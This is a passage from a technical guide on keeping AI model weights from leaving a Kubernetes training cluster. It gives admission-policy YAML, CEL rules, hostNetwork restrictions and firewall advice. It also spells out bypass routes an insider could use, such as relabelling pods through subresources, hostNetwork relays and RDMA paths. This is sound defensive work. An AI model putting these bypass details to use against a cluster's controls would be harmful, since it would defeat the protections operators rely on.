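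When jobs are restricted by default, a mistyped label makes a job fail when it tries to reach something, and its owner notices. The same mistake removes the limits if `weights-strict` is the only policy, and the job runs normally. An admission rule that requires the label prevents this, but only while the rule is in force. If someone turns it off, restriction by default still covers missing and misspelled labels.

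The label that relaxes the restrictions needs its own control, because otherwise an insider could use it. A CEL rule can check a user's permissions, and Kubernetes' *KEP-3716* gives an example that exempts users who hold a permission called `breakglass`. Kubernetes' role-based access control accepts custom permissions like this one.

Copying the example to a rule about pods would not work well. The Job controller creates a Job's pods, so the rule would check the controller's permissions and not the engineer's. The rule can check the service account that the pod will run under:

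```
variables.profile != 'open' ||
authorizer.serviceAccount(request.namespace, object.spec.serviceAccountName)
  .group('').resource('pods').namespace(request.namespace)
  .check('relax-egress').allowed()
```

Here `variables.profile` stands for the value of the pod's `egress-profile` label, and `relax-egress` is an invented permission. Anyone who can create pods in a namespace can choose any service account there, so no service account in a namespace that holds weights should have this permission. Administrators also need to look for roles that use the wildcard `*` to grant every action on pods, since that includes `relax-egress`.

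If every pod in `weights-training` needs the same limits, the simplest policy has an empty selector, which covers the whole namespace, so a wrong label can't exempt a pod. Labels are useful when pods need different connections, for instance if trainers must reach a storage service that evaluation pods should not. An administrator can combine the two by setting a firm outer limit for the whole namespace, such as the Admin-tier policy `weights-no-internet`, and using labels to choose among narrower policies within it.

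### A policy that requires the label

A built-in validating rule consists of at least two objects. The ValidatingAdmissionPolicy contains the test, and a binding puts it into effect. This policy requires the label on new pods and protects it on running ones:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: require-egress-profile.example.com
spec:
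  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods", "pods/status", "pods/binding", "bindings"]
  variables:
  - name: profile
    expression: >-
      has(object.metadata.labels) &&
      'egress-profile' in object.metadata.labels
      ? object.metadata.labels['egress-profile'] : '(none)'
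  - name: oldProfile
    expression: >-
      oldObject != null && has(oldObject.metadata.labels) &&
      'egress-profile' in oldObject.metadata.labels
      ? oldObject.metadata.labels['egress-profile'] : '(none)'
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      variables.profile == 'weights' ||
      (request.operation == 'UPDATE' &&
       variables.profile == variables.oldProfile) ||
      (request.kind.kind == 'Binding' &&
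       variables.profile == '(none)')
    messageExpression: "'egress-profile must be weights, found ' + variables.profile"
    reason: Forbidden
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: require-egress-profile-weights.example.com
spec:
  policyName: require-egress-profile.example.com
  validationActions: [Deny, Audit]
  matchResources:
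    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: weights-training
```

`matchConstraints` lists the requests that the policy tests. The empty string in `apiGroups` means the core API group, which includes pods. `UPDATE` includes requests that change only part of an object.

The two variables hold the new and old values of the label. The `has` test comes first because a pod may have no labels, and reading a missing field causes an error. If the label is missing, the variable gets the value `(none)`, which can't match a real label because Kubernetes doesn't allow parentheses in label values.

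The validation passes if any of its three conditions is true. When a pod is created, only the first can be true, so the label must be exactly `weights`. The other two cover changes to existing pods. If the validation fails, `messageExpression` produces the message the sender receives, including the value found, and `reason: Forbidden` sets the error type.

`failurePolicy` determines what happens when evaluating a policy causes an error. If an administrator writes `object.labels` instead of `object.metadata.labels`, Kubernetes stores the policy with a warning in its status, but evaluating the expression causes an error. The API server then refuses the request if `failurePolicy` is `Fail` and lets it through if it is `Ignore`. If a validation evaluates to false without an error, the binding's `validationActions` determine the result. `Deny` refuses the request, and `Audit` records the failure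 in the audit log. With only `Warn` or `Audit`, the API server admits the pod.

The documentation is inconsistent on two of these points. According to one sentence on the main page, `failurePolicy` also applies when an expression evaluates to false, but the Kubernetes field reference contradicts this. The field reference lists only an object's name and a few other metadata fields as accessible, but the main page includes `object.metadata.labels` among the fields that expressions can read. An administrator can settle both questions by submitting a pod without the label.

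The binding selects the namespace by its fixed name label. If it instead selected pods by `egress-profile` through the `objectSelector` field, the rule would test only pods that already had that label. Kubernetes' *MatchResources* warns that users could skip such a rule by setting labels. A policy with no binding has no effect, and Kubernetes accepts it without reporting an error.

A second policy can apply the same test to Jobs, reading the label from `object.spec.template.metadata.labels`, so that engineers get the error at submission.

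*Static pods* escape both policies. The kubelet on a node can start them from a local file without the API server. It then creates a *mirror pod*, a record that makes the static pod visible in the API. Kubernetes' *KEP-1314* (2019) explains that the kubelet still runs the static pod if an admission rule refuses the mirror pod. Adding a static pod normally requires access to the node's files or to the source from which its kubelet reads static pod definitions, so administrators have to protect both.

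### Keeping the label on a running pod

The rule also tests pod updates, requiring the label to be `weights` or to stay unchanged. Without this condition, anyone allowed to update pods could submit a compliant trainer and later change its label to `debug`. `weights-strict` would then stop selecting the trainer, and the plugin would lift the restrictions.

The second possibility matters when an administrator introduces the rule in a namespace where unlabeled pods are already running. If every update had to include `egress-profile: weights`, the API server would reject the kubelet's reports on those pods and the Job controller's routine changes to them. *Validate Rules* describes the same compromise in Kyverno, a policy engine that works through webhooks. Kyverno lets an existing object keep violating a new rule, but once an update makes the object comply, later updates cannot make it violate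 the rule again.

When introducing the rule, an administrator should list the unlabeled pods and either label or delete them. Until then, those pods stay unrestricted, even if someone corrects the template in their Job, because changing a template doesn't change existing pods.

A user can change a pod's labels through an ordinary update or through two of the pod's *subresources*, which are separate addresses in the Kubernetes API for particular operations on an object. A rule that matches `pods` doesn't match subresources.

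The kubelet reports a pod's condition through `pods/status`, but requests to that address can also change the pod's labels and annotations. KEP-1314 proposed barring nodes from changing labels this way, out of concern that an attacker on one compromised node could relabel pods to manipulate controllers elsewhere. The restriction covers nodes, but other programs with access to `pods/status` may still be able to change labels. A program can also change them by accident. *Fix pod metadata overwritten caused by updateStatus*, a code change proposed on GitHub, describes a program whose status reports could replace a pod's labels with older values.

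The scheduler sends its choice of node to `pods/binding`, in an object called Binding. Kubernetes' *KEP-4742* (2025) made the API server copy labels from the Binding to the pod, overwriting existing ones, so that programs could learn which zone or region they run in. The feature reached beta in v1.35. The built-in plugin that adds labels to the Binding copies only an explicit list from the node, according to its code documentation, *package podtopologylabels*. But the API server copies every label on the Binding, and KEP-4742 suggests that administrators use a webhook to add more. A webhook that copied all of a node's labels could overwrite the pod's `egress-profile` label if the node had a label with that name.

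The API server writes these labels without a separate update request for the pod, so the rule has to test the Binding itself. The scheduler's Bindings normally have no `egress-profile` label, and requiring one would stop the cluster from scheduling any pod in the namespace. The third condition therefore allows a Binding without the label and rejects one that sets it to anything but `weights`. The rule also lists `bindings`, an older endpoint that accepts the same object.

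The documentation lists two more subresources that change a pod. `pods/resize` adjusts its processor and memory allowances, and `pods/ephemeralContainers` adds a temporary debugging container. Neither bypasses the network policy, since a debugging container shares the pod's network address and restrictions. However, anyone who adds a debugging container can run new code inside the pod, which is a good reason to limit who can add one.

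Matching every subresource with `pods/*` would be simpler, but it would also cover `pods/eviction`, which administrators use to clear pods from a node before maintenance. An eviction request has no `egress-profile` label, so the rule would refuse it.

### Setting the label automatically

Engineers will forget the label, and a cluster can add it for them. Kubernetes' *Mutating Admission Policy* describes a built-in way to do this without a webhook, stable since v1.36:

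```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: MutatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: set-egress-profile.example.com
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  reinvocationPolicy: IfNeeded
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: label-is-missing
    expression: >-
      !has(object.metadata.labels) ||
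      !('egress-profile' in object.metadata.labels)
  mutations:
  - patchType: ApplyConfiguration
    applyConfiguration:
      expression: >-
        Object{
          metadata: Object.metadata{
            labels: {"egress-profile": "weights"}
          }
        }
```

The expression under `mutations` describes part of a pod, which the API server merges into the submitted pod, leaving other labels unchanged. The same change could use JSON Patch, a format that lists individual edits, but adding one label that way fails if the pod has no labels yet. The policy needs a MutatingAdmissionPolicyBinding, which can select the namespace as the validating binding does but has no `validationActions`.

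The match condition limits the policy to pods that lack the label. Without this condition, the policy would also overwrite wrong values, so a misspelled label would never cause an error. A wrong value can mean that the engineer intended the pod for another network profile, so it seems better to refuse the pod and let the engineer decide.

If a second policy validates Jobs, it has to accept a pod template with no label, or it will reject the Job before the mutating policy can label the pods. It can still reject a template with the wrong label value.

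The validating policy is still necessary because other programs may change the pod after the mutating policy has run. Kubernetes' *KEP-3962* (2023) has the API server run its built-in mutating code first, then mutating policies, and then mutating webhooks in alphabetical order. A webhook that rewrites a pod's labels could therefore remove `egress-profile` or change its value. `reinvocationPolicy: IfNeeded` lets the mutating policy run again after such a change, but its match condition is false if the label is present with a wrong value, so the policy would not correct it. *KEP-3962* strongly recommends checking the final object with a validating policy. The validating policy also catches unlabeled pods if someone deletes the mutating policy or its binding.

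### Four specifications traced through the rules

Suppose both policies are in force in `weights-training`, and an engineer submits four pods.

The first pod has the label `egress-profile: weights`. The mutating policy's match condition is false, so the API server skips that policy. In the validating policy, `profile` is `weights` and the first condition is true. The API server stores the pod, and the `weights-strict` network policy selects it.

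A pod with no `egress-profile` label matches the mutating policy, which adds the label before validation. The pod then looks like the first pod, so it passes. Without the mutating policy, `profile` would be `(none)`. Because the request creates a pod, neither the update condition nor the Binding condition could be true, and the API server would reject the request.

If the label is mistyped as `egress-profile: weight`, the mutating policy doesn't change it because the label already exists. Validation then fails because the value isn't `weights`, and the engineer gets an error ending in "egress-profile must be weights, found weight". If the typo were in a Job's template and no rule checked Jobs, the controller would get this error instead, and the engineer would have to look for it in the Job's events.

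The fourth pod starts with the correct label, and a day later someone with permission to update pods tries to change it to `debug`. In that request, `profile` is `debug` and `oldProfile` is `weights`. The first condition is false because the new value is wrong, and the second is false because the value has changed. The API server rejects the update, so the pod keeps its label and its restrictions. It also rejects the change if the request goes to `pods/status`. A Binding with `egress-profile: debug` fails too, because the third condition accepts only a Binding without the label.

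| Specification | Validating policy alone | Both policies |
|---|---|---|
| `egress-profile: weights` | Accepted | Accepted |
| No `egress-profile` label | Refused | Labeled, then accepted |
| `egress-profile: weight` | Refused | Refused |
| Correct label, later changed to `debug` | Pod accepted, change refused | Pod accepted, change refused |

### Checking that the network policy exists

The label does nothing if `weights-strict` is missing, perhaps because someone deleted it or an administrator forgot to create it in a new namespace. A CEL expression cannot search the cluster for the policy. But a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can use another object as a *parameter*, a source of settings that the API server looks up before it evaluates the expressions. Parameters can be built-in types of object, so the rule can name a NetworkPolicy as its parameter and refuse the pod if the API server doesn't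 find it:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: require-weights-strict.example.com
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  paramKind:
    apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
    kind: NetworkPolicy
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  validations:
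  - expression: "params != null"
    message: "the binding does not name a NetworkPolicy"
  - expression: >-
      params.spec.podSelector.matchLabels == {'egress-profile': 'weights'} &&
      !has(params.spec.podSelector.matchExpressions) &&
      'Egress' in params.spec.policyTypes
    message: "weights-strict must select egress-profile=weights for egress"
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
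kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: require-weights-strict-binding.example.com
spec:
  policyName: require-weights-strict.example.com
  validationActions: [Deny, Audit]
  paramRef:
    name: weights-strict
    parameterNotFoundAction: Deny
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: weights-training
```

The binding gives the NetworkPolicy's name but no namespace, so the API server looks in the pod's namespace, according to Kubernetes' *ParamRef*. One binding can therefore cover many namespaces that each have their own `weights-strict`. If the NetworkPolicy is missing, `parameterNotFoundAction: Deny` makes the API server apply `failurePolicy`, so it refuses the pod only if `failurePolicy` is set to `Fail` and admits it if set to `Ignore`.

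The second validation checks the contents of the NetworkPolicy. Someone could keep the name `weights-strict` but add `team: vision` to the selector alongside `egress-profile: weights`, which would leave most trainers unrestricted. The expression therefore requires the selector to contain only `egress-profile: weights` and the policy to cover egress.

This test is separate from `require-egress-profile` because it should apply only to new pods. If it also applied to updates, deleting `weights-strict` would make the API server refuse the kubelet's status reports for every pod in the namespace.

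Confirming that `weights-strict` exists is not enough, because a second NetworkPolicy can add permissions to it. Parameters can help here too. If the binding contains `selector: {}` instead of a name, the API server evaluates the expressions once for every NetworkPolicy in the namespace, and all of them have to pass. A third policy could use this expression:

```
!has(params.spec.egress) || params.spec.egress.all(rule,
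  has(rule.to) && size(rule.to) > 0 &&
  rule.to.all(dest, !has(dest.ipBlock)))
```

The expression requires every egress rule to name its destinations and rejects any range of IP addresses. The `debug-egress` policy has a rule with no destinations, so the API server refuses new pods in the namespace while that policy exists. If jobs need a storage service outside the cluster, the administrator has to add an exception for its address. The expression doesn't reject a rule that allows traffic to another namespace, where a pod with internet access could act as a relay.

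The API server applies this test only when someone creates a pod, so it doesn't protect pods that are already running. To make the API server refuse `debug-egress` itself, an administrator can use the same expression in a policy that matches NetworkPolicies, with `object` in place of `params`. Kyverno's documentation has a rule with a similar purpose, which stops everyone except cluster administrators from changing NetworkPolicies whose names end in `-default`, but someone can still add a permissive policy under a different name.

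Where ClusterNetworkPolicy is available, it is worth having the admission rule check that one exists too, because no NetworkPolicy can override a denial in its Admin tier. The rule's parameter would be the policy `weights-no-internet`. If the cluster doesn't have the ClusterNetworkPolicy type, Kubernetes treats the rule as misconfigured, and `failurePolicy: Fail` refuses the pods.

### Lookups by Kyverno and Gatekeeper

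A rule cannot use built-in parameters to check more generally whether any NetworkPolicy selects a given pod. The API server finds parameters by name or label, and if it finds several, the rule must pass for all of them, with no option to require only one. A webhook can make this check because it runs ordinary software.

Kyverno can fetch other objects from the API server while it handles an admission request. In an example from Kyverno, a rule reads the chosen node's name from a Binding, fetches the node, and copies one of its labels to the pod as an annotation. A rule for weight-bearing jobs could fetch all NetworkPolicies in the pod's namespace and count those that select the pod. Kyverno's service account needs permission to read them, and each lookup sends another request to the API server. The example includes a warning that Kyverno may ignore Bindings because of a filter in its settings.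 An administrator who uses Kyverno to protect `egress-profile` from changes through a Binding would have to remove that filter first.

Gatekeeper, another webhook-based policy engine, usually keeps copies of other objects. The administrator lists the types to copy, and rules written in Rego search the copies. This avoids a request to the API server for each lookup, but a copy can be slightly out of date, so Gatekeeper might admit a pod just after someone has deleted the policy it depends on. If the administrator forgets to list NetworkPolicies, the rule finds none, and its result depends on how it handles that case.

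| | Built-in policy | Kyverno | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it finds a NetworkPolicy | By name or label, as a parameter | By a request to the API server | In its own copy of selected objects |
| Can require that at least one policy selects the pod | No | Yes | Yes |
| Needs a webhook to be running | No | Yes | Yes |

The built-in policy is the better choice for the label requirement. The check has to refuse pods whenever it cannot evaluate them, and KEP-3488 argues that this is much safer inside the API server, where a network fault between the server and a webhook cannot block every request. Most clusters don't need the general search for NetworkPolicies, because administrators who create `weights-strict` themselves know its name, so a parameter is enough.

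### Why an existing policy may not restrict the pod

Finding `weights-strict` shows only that the API server has stored it, not that the plugin enforces it. The plugin's agent on one node could be running with old settings or failing to load new rules, even if the plugin works on most nodes. The API server checks a new pod before the scheduler chooses a node, so a rule on pod creation usually cannot account for that node's condition.

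An administrator could give the admission rule better evidence. KEP-3488 suggests that a controller can collect information from elsewhere in the cluster and write it to an object that a rule reads as a parameter. A controller might regularly start a test pod on each node, try a forbidden connection, and record the result in a ConfigMap, a simple object for storing settings. A rule on Bindings could then refuse any node without a recent pass:

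```
object.target.name in params.data &&
params.data[object.target.name] == 'passed'
```

A Binding names the chosen node, so this rule can check the node, which a rule on pod creation usually can't do. A second rule must refuse new pods with `spec.nodeName` already set, because those pods go straight to a node without a Binding. The controller has to remove old results, or a node that passed last week would still count. Even a recent pass only shows that the plugin blocked a test pod's connection a few minutes earlier, and the plugin could still fail before the trainer starts or while it is running.

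## When may a training job use the host's network?

A pod that sets `hostNetwork: true` uses its node's network interfaces and address, so it can bypass the `weights-strict` policy even if it has the label `egress-profile: weights` and passes the label check. Engineers usually use this setting for speed, because it is a simple way to give a pod the special network cards that large training jobs rely on. Most current platforms can provide these cards another way, so administrators can refuse the setting by default and make few exceptions.

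### What a pod gains from its node's network

A pod with `hostNetwork: true` has no network interface of its own for the network plugin to filter. Its programs open connections from the node's address, as the kubelet and the node's other system software do.

Kubernetes doesn't define how a NetworkPolicy affects a pod on the host's network, but there should be only two possible results. If the network plugin can distinguish the pod's traffic from all other traffic on the node, it applies the policy as usual. Otherwise, and more commonly, it ignores the pod when matching selectors and treats the pod's traffic as the node's. Neither plugin that Google offers on GKE enforces network policies on these pods, according to Google Cloud's *Control communication between Pods and Services using network policies*. Azure's Cilium-based plugin has the same limitation because the pods share the host's identity,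 according to Microsoft.

The Kubernetes design document for ClusterNetworkPolicy excludes host-networked pods from the pods that a policy can select, so `weights-no-internet` doesn't restrict them even though it covers the whole namespace. Red Hat's OpenShift feature request *AdminNetworkPolicy should work for HostNetwork pods*, which concerns ClusterNetworkPolicy's predecessor, is still unresolved.

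The hostNetwork setting is also dangerous on pods that hold no weights. NetworkPolicies always let a pod connect to its own node's address, and a hostNetwork pod can accept connections there. An insider could start a hostNetwork pod on a training pod's node, have code in the training pod send it the weights, and forward them from there. The ban therefore has to cover every namespace whose pods can share a node with a job that holds weights. A hostNetwork pod can also reach services that listen only on the node's loopback address. If it has the `NET_RAW` capability, which container runtimes commonly grant by default, it may be able to capture other pods' packets.

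### Which training set-ups still need it?

When a training job runs on many machines, its GPUs constantly exchange data, which is called *collective communication*. Jobs on NVIDIA GPUs usually do this through the NCCL library. The fastest set-ups use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data between machines' memories without the operating system handling each transfer. If a pod cannot use those cards, NCCL falls back to ordinary TCP connections, which are far slower.

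Oracle's guide *Running PyTorch Jobs on OKE Using Host Network with RDMA* describes the clearest case of a set-up that requires hostNetwork. In this set-up on OKE, Oracle's managed Kubernetes service, the pod gets the node's RDMA interfaces by sharing the host's network. It also needs privileged mode and access to the node's `/dev/infiniband` directory. Some of the guide's examples tolerate every *taint*, a mark on a node that keeps away pods without a matching toleration. An engineer who copied one of these examples could run a privileged trainer on a node that administrators had reserved for something else.

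Oracle now offers an add-on, the NVIDIA Network Operator, that can avoid this. It uses SR-IOV, which makes one physical network card appear as several virtual ones, and Kubernetes assigns these to pods. The add-on is off by default and works only on Oracle's "enhanced clusters". NVIDIA's *Multinode Networking* describes this kind of set-up on Oracle's cloud, using a request for network devices and an annotation that attaches them to the pod.

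Google's GPUDirect-TCPXO, a networking system for its A3 Mega machines, can work with or without hostNetwork. According to Google Cloud's *Maximize GPU network bandwidth in Standard mode clusters*, a pod needs `hostNetwork: true` unless it has annotations that give it the GPU devices and eight extra network interfaces. NVIDIA's *GKE TCPXO Networking Prerequisites* recommends using the annotations with `hostNetwork: false` so that network policies keep working. In a test with 16 GPUs on two nodes, this configuration reached about 340 GB/s on 16 GB messages, compared with about 4 GB/s without TCPXO. NVIDIA gives no figure for TCPXO with hostNetwork, so the test doesn't show whether the safer configuration is slower.

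The pod still needs unusual access. NVIDIA's configuration runs a helper container with the `NET_ADMIN` capability, which allows changes to network settings, and mounts the node's `/sys` and `/proc/sys` directories. `NET_ADMIN` applies to the pod's own network unless the pod uses hostNetwork, in which case the helper could change the node's routes and firewall.

It is less clear whether jobs on TPUs, Google's AI chips, need the host's network. Google Cloud's *Deploy TPU Multislices in GKE* gives two versions of the same example job. The version for Standard clusters sets both `hostNetwork: true` and `privileged: true`, while the version for Autopilot clusters, where Google manages the nodes, sets neither. This suggests that the job can run without `hostNetwork`, although it may be slower. DRANET's *GKE and Cloud TPU v6e (Trillium)* describes a possible replacement for `hostNetwork`, in which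 an administrator adds two virtual network cards to the machine and passes them directly to the pod.

DRANET builds on Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA), a Kubernetes feature in which a pod claims a device and the scheduler finds a node with one available. Google's managed version also assigns RDMA cards to pods, according to Google Cloud's *Allocate network resources by using GKE managed DRANET*. A pod can get Amazon's network device for multi-machine jobs, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), through either a DRA driver or an older device plugin, which presents devices as a resource that a pod can request (AWS, *Manage EFA devices on Amazon EKS*). AWS's *Announcing Kubernetes Dynamic Resource Allocation for Elastic Fabric Adapter* (2026) recommends the driver for new deployments on Kubernetes 1.34 or later, but recommends keeping the plugin on clusters that use Karpenter or EKS Auto Mode to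 manage nodes.

On CoreWeave, a GPU cloud provider, a pod requests the `rdma/ib` resource. NCCL sets up its connections through the pod's ordinary interface, then moves the data over InfiniBand, a network built for RDMA. On Azure, according to NVIDIA, the pod similarly requests RDMA devices and receives the `IPC_LOCK` capability, which lets it keep memory in place while the network cards read it. The steps for CoreWeave, Amazon and Azure do not include `hostNetwork`.

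| Set-up | `hostNetwork: true`? | How else the pod can get network cards |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, RDMA guide | Required | SR-IOV virtual cards |
| Google, TCPXO | Only without the annotations | Annotations for eight extra interfaces |
| Google, TPU Multislice on Standard | In Google's example | DRANET, for TPU v6e |
| Google, TPU Multislice on Autopilot | No | Not needed |
| CoreWeave, InfiniBand | No | A request for `rdma/ib` |
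| Amazon, EFA | No | DRA driver or device plugin |
| Azure, InfiniBand | No | Device plugin or NVIDIA Network Operator |

Developers that run their own clusters can use SR-IOV as well. The sample pod in NVIDIA's *Deploy SR-IOV Network with RDMA* doesn't set hostNetwork, but it is privileged. An administrator who bans only hostNetwork would therefore still admit a pod that can take over its node.

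### Refusing hostNetwork, with narrow exceptions

Kubernetes' Baseline and Restricted Pod Security Standards both forbid hostNetwork, but they apply to whole namespaces and also forbid the `NET_ADMIN` capability and node directories that TCPXO needs. An administrator who needs finer control can write a separate rule. This one refuses hostNetwork everywhere except for one service account, in one namespace, on one group of nodes:

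```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: restrict-host-network.example.com
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: uses-host-network
    expression: object.spec.?hostNetwork.orValue(false)
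  variables:
  - name: containers
    expression: >-
      object.spec.containers +
      object.spec.?initContainers.orValue([])
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      request.namespace == 'weights-rdma' &&
      object.spec.serviceAccountName == 'rdma-trainer' &&
      object.spec.?nodeSelector[?'node-restriction.kubernetes.io/pool']
      .orValue('') == 'weights-rdma'
    message: "hostNetwork is allowed only for approved RDMA jobs"
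    reason: Forbidden
  - expression: >-
      variables.containers.all(c,
        !c.?securityContext.?privileged.orValue(false) &&
        c.?securityContext.?capabilities.?add.orValue([])
        .all(name, name == 'IPC_LOCK'))
    message: "hostNetwork pods may not be privileged or add capabilities other than IPC_LOCK"
    reason: Forbidden
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
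metadata:
  name: restrict-host-network-binding.example.com
spec:
  policyName: restrict-host-network.example.com
  validationActions: [Deny, Audit]
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchExpressions:
      - key: kubernetes.io/metadata.name
        operator: NotIn
        values: [kube-system]
```

The question marks allow for fields that may be missing, and `orValue` supplies a default. The match condition skips pods that don't use the host's network. The policy only needs to check new pods because nobody can change `hostNetwork` on an existing pod.

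The binding excludes `kube-system` because some cluster components, often including the network plugin's agents, need hostNetwork. Any pod in that namespace can therefore use hostNetwork, so only administrators should be able to create pods there.

Of the three conditions for an exception, the namespace is the main barrier to an insider. Anyone who can create pods in `weights-rdma` can choose `rdma-trainer` as the service account, so the service account condition mainly prevents accidents, such as an evaluation job that inherits hostNetwork from a copied template. An administrator should let only a few people submit jobs in `weights-rdma`. The label rule and `weights-strict` should also apply in this namespace, for the pods that don't use hostNetwork.

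The third condition makes the scheduler place the pod in a particular *node pool*, a group of similarly configured nodes. Kubernetes' NodeRestriction admission plugin stops a kubelet from setting labels that begin with `node-restriction.kubernetes.io/`. If the pool is identified by such a label and the plugin is enabled, an attacker who controls a node outside the pool cannot use that node's kubelet credentials to add it to the pool and receive training pods.

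Other jobs also have to stay out of the pool. An administrator can taint its nodes, but a pod that tolerates every taint, as in some of Oracle's examples, could still run there. A second rule, for pods outside `weights-rdma` and `kube-system`, can refuse such tolerations:

```
!has(object.spec.tolerations) || object.spec.tolerations.all(t,
  has(t.key) && t.key != 'example.com/weights-rdma')
```

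A toleration that names the pool's taint fails the test. One that covers every taint also fails, because it has no key. This rule should cover updates as well as new pods, because Kubernetes lets users add tolerations to a pod that is still waiting for a node.

Oracle's example job would fail the hostNetwork rule even with the right namespace, service account and pool, because it is privileged and adds the `SYS_ADMIN` capability. Privileged mode lets the container open the RDMA device files it mounts. A device plugin can grant access to only those files, so the administrator should try that first. Even an unprivileged pod can be dangerous if it may mount any directory on the node, so the exception should also list the permitted paths.

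The rule doesn't affect pods that are already running, so an administrator should look for existing hostNetwork pods before turning the rule on. Trend Micro, a security company, publishes two commands for listing them, but the second leaves out `kube-system`, where an unexpected hostNetwork pod would matter most. Alauda's *Network Security Policy* includes a similar ban written for Kyverno and a way to test it. Submitting a pod with hostNetwork should fail, and submitting one without it should work.

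### Why the rule does not check who submitted the job

A policy that checks pods usually can't limit `hostNetwork` to certain people, because the request to create a pod usually comes from a controller. With JobSet, which manages several Jobs as one unit, JobSet's controller creates the Jobs and the Job controller creates the pods. When the API server checks a pod, `request.userInfo.username` therefore contains something like `system:serviceaccount:kube-system:job-controller` instead of the engineer's username.

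Suppose a rule allows hostNetwork only for pods created by an engineer called Alice. It would accept a pod she creates directly but refuse the hostNetwork pods of any Job she submits, because the Job controller creates those under its own name. Allowing the Job controller as well would let her Jobs use the host's network, but also the Jobs of everyone else who can submit one.

A rule can check who submits a Job or JobSet, which helps record who asked for the exception. But each type of object needs its own rule because each stores the pod's settings in a different place. A Job has them under `spec.template.spec`, a JobSet has them two templates deep, and Volcano, the scheduling system in some of Oracle's examples, has them in a list of tasks. The submitter may also be a deployment tool that serves a whole team. The pod rule therefore checks the namespace and service account, and role-based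 access control decides who can submit jobs there.

### What still restrains an excepted job

On most clusters, network policies don't restrict a job that has an exception to use the host's network, but a firewall on the node can. Cilium includes such a firewall, and its *Host Policies* explains how to control it with a CiliumClusterwideNetworkPolicy that selects nodes instead of pods. The policy applies to the node's own traffic, including traffic from hostNetwork pods, and can limit outbound connections by address and port. An administrator has to enable the host firewall when installing Cilium.

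The firewall treats all of this traffic as coming from the same source, so if the kubelet may connect to the API server and the container runtime may download images from a registry, the trainer may do both. An internal registry helps a great deal because the node then needs no connection to a public one. Cilium's example policy for outbound traffic is too loose for nodes that hold weights because it allows port 443 to any address. The example also selects nodes labeled `ingress-worker`, although its description says `egress-worker`, so anyone who copies it has to correct the selector.

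Cilium's host firewall does not work with IPsec and has no effect on the host's WireGuard interfaces, so a developer that uses either to encrypt traffic between nodes needs to check for a conflict. When an administrator first enforces a host policy, Cilium may drop legitimate replies for a few seconds. A mistake in the policy can also cut the node off from the control plane, so it makes sense to try the policy on one node first.

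Calico's equivalent is the host endpoint, which represents a node's network interface. An administrator can apply a GlobalNetworkPolicy to it. Microsoft's *Secure traffic between pods by using network policies in AKS* lists Host Endpoint among the additional features that Calico offers on Azure's managed Kubernetes service. By default, Calico keeps several "failsafe" ports open so that administrators don't lock themselves out. These include the outbound ports for DNS and the Kubernetes API, which are open to any address. On nodes that hold weights, administrators should limit the failsafe ports to the addresses that the node needs.

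Dedicated nodes make either firewall more useful. If the pool runs only jobs with an exception and essential system software, the firewall doesn't have to allow connections for other workloads. No other team's pods run there either, so a compromised trainer can't capture their packets.

If a host-network exception also has to allow privileged mode, the job can remove the node's firewall, so that firewall only prevents accidents. A reliable limit on such a job has to be outside the node, for instance in a cloud network with no route to the internet.

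### Exceptions or a different set-up?

Granting an exception takes an afternoon, and the job keeps its current speed. But administrators have to maintain a separate node pool and firewall policy for as long as the exception lasts, and the firewall has to allow everything that either the node or the job needs. `weights-strict` can be much narrower because it covers only the job.

Moving to another set-up can be a lot of work. Administrators have to create a new cluster to use TCPXO, because Google does not let them add the multiple networks it needs to an existing cluster. Google Cloud says that GPUDirect-TCPX, the equivalent for its A3 High machines, works only on GKE 1.33 or earlier. Those versions do not support ClusterNetworkPolicy, so a cluster that uses TCPX has to rely on Cilium's own cluster-wide policies. On self-managed clusters, NVIDIA says that DRA support for SR-IOV in its Network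 Operator is still a technology preview in version 26.7.0, though the older SR-IOV method does not depend on DRA.

An exception is hard to justify for a new GPU cluster on any of the five clouds in the table, since each can give pods fast network cards without hostNetwork. Exceptions make more sense for existing Oracle clusters that follow the RDMA guide, and for TPU jobs on Standard clusters until someone has tested them without hostNetwork. Such an exception should have an end date, or it will probably outlast the hardware it was meant for.

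Engineers should check a job's speed after moving it off the host's network, because a mistake may not produce an error. On CoreWeave, a pod that doesn't request `rdma/ib` can still start, but NCCL then uses TCP. NCCL's debug log contains `NET/IB` if the job is using RDMA and `NET/Socket` if it has fallen back to TCP. Without this check, a team might blame the new set-up for a slow job and ask for hostNetwork again.

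Removing hostNetwork makes `weights-strict` apply to the pod's ordinary interface again, but not necessarily to the extra interfaces that carry GPU traffic. On GKE, for example, the TCPXO cards bypass the packet-processing programs that Google's network plugin normally installs.

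## Do egress rules reach the high-speed network between GPUs?

Egress rules mostly don't reach the high-speed network between GPUs. A trainer can comply with `weights-strict` on its ordinary interface and still send the weights over RDMA to any machine it can reach on the GPU network, because the network plugin never handles those packets. The GPU network's own switches and cards have to limit this traffic. Admission can control which of these networks a job joins.

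### How an RDMA transfer avoids the network plugin

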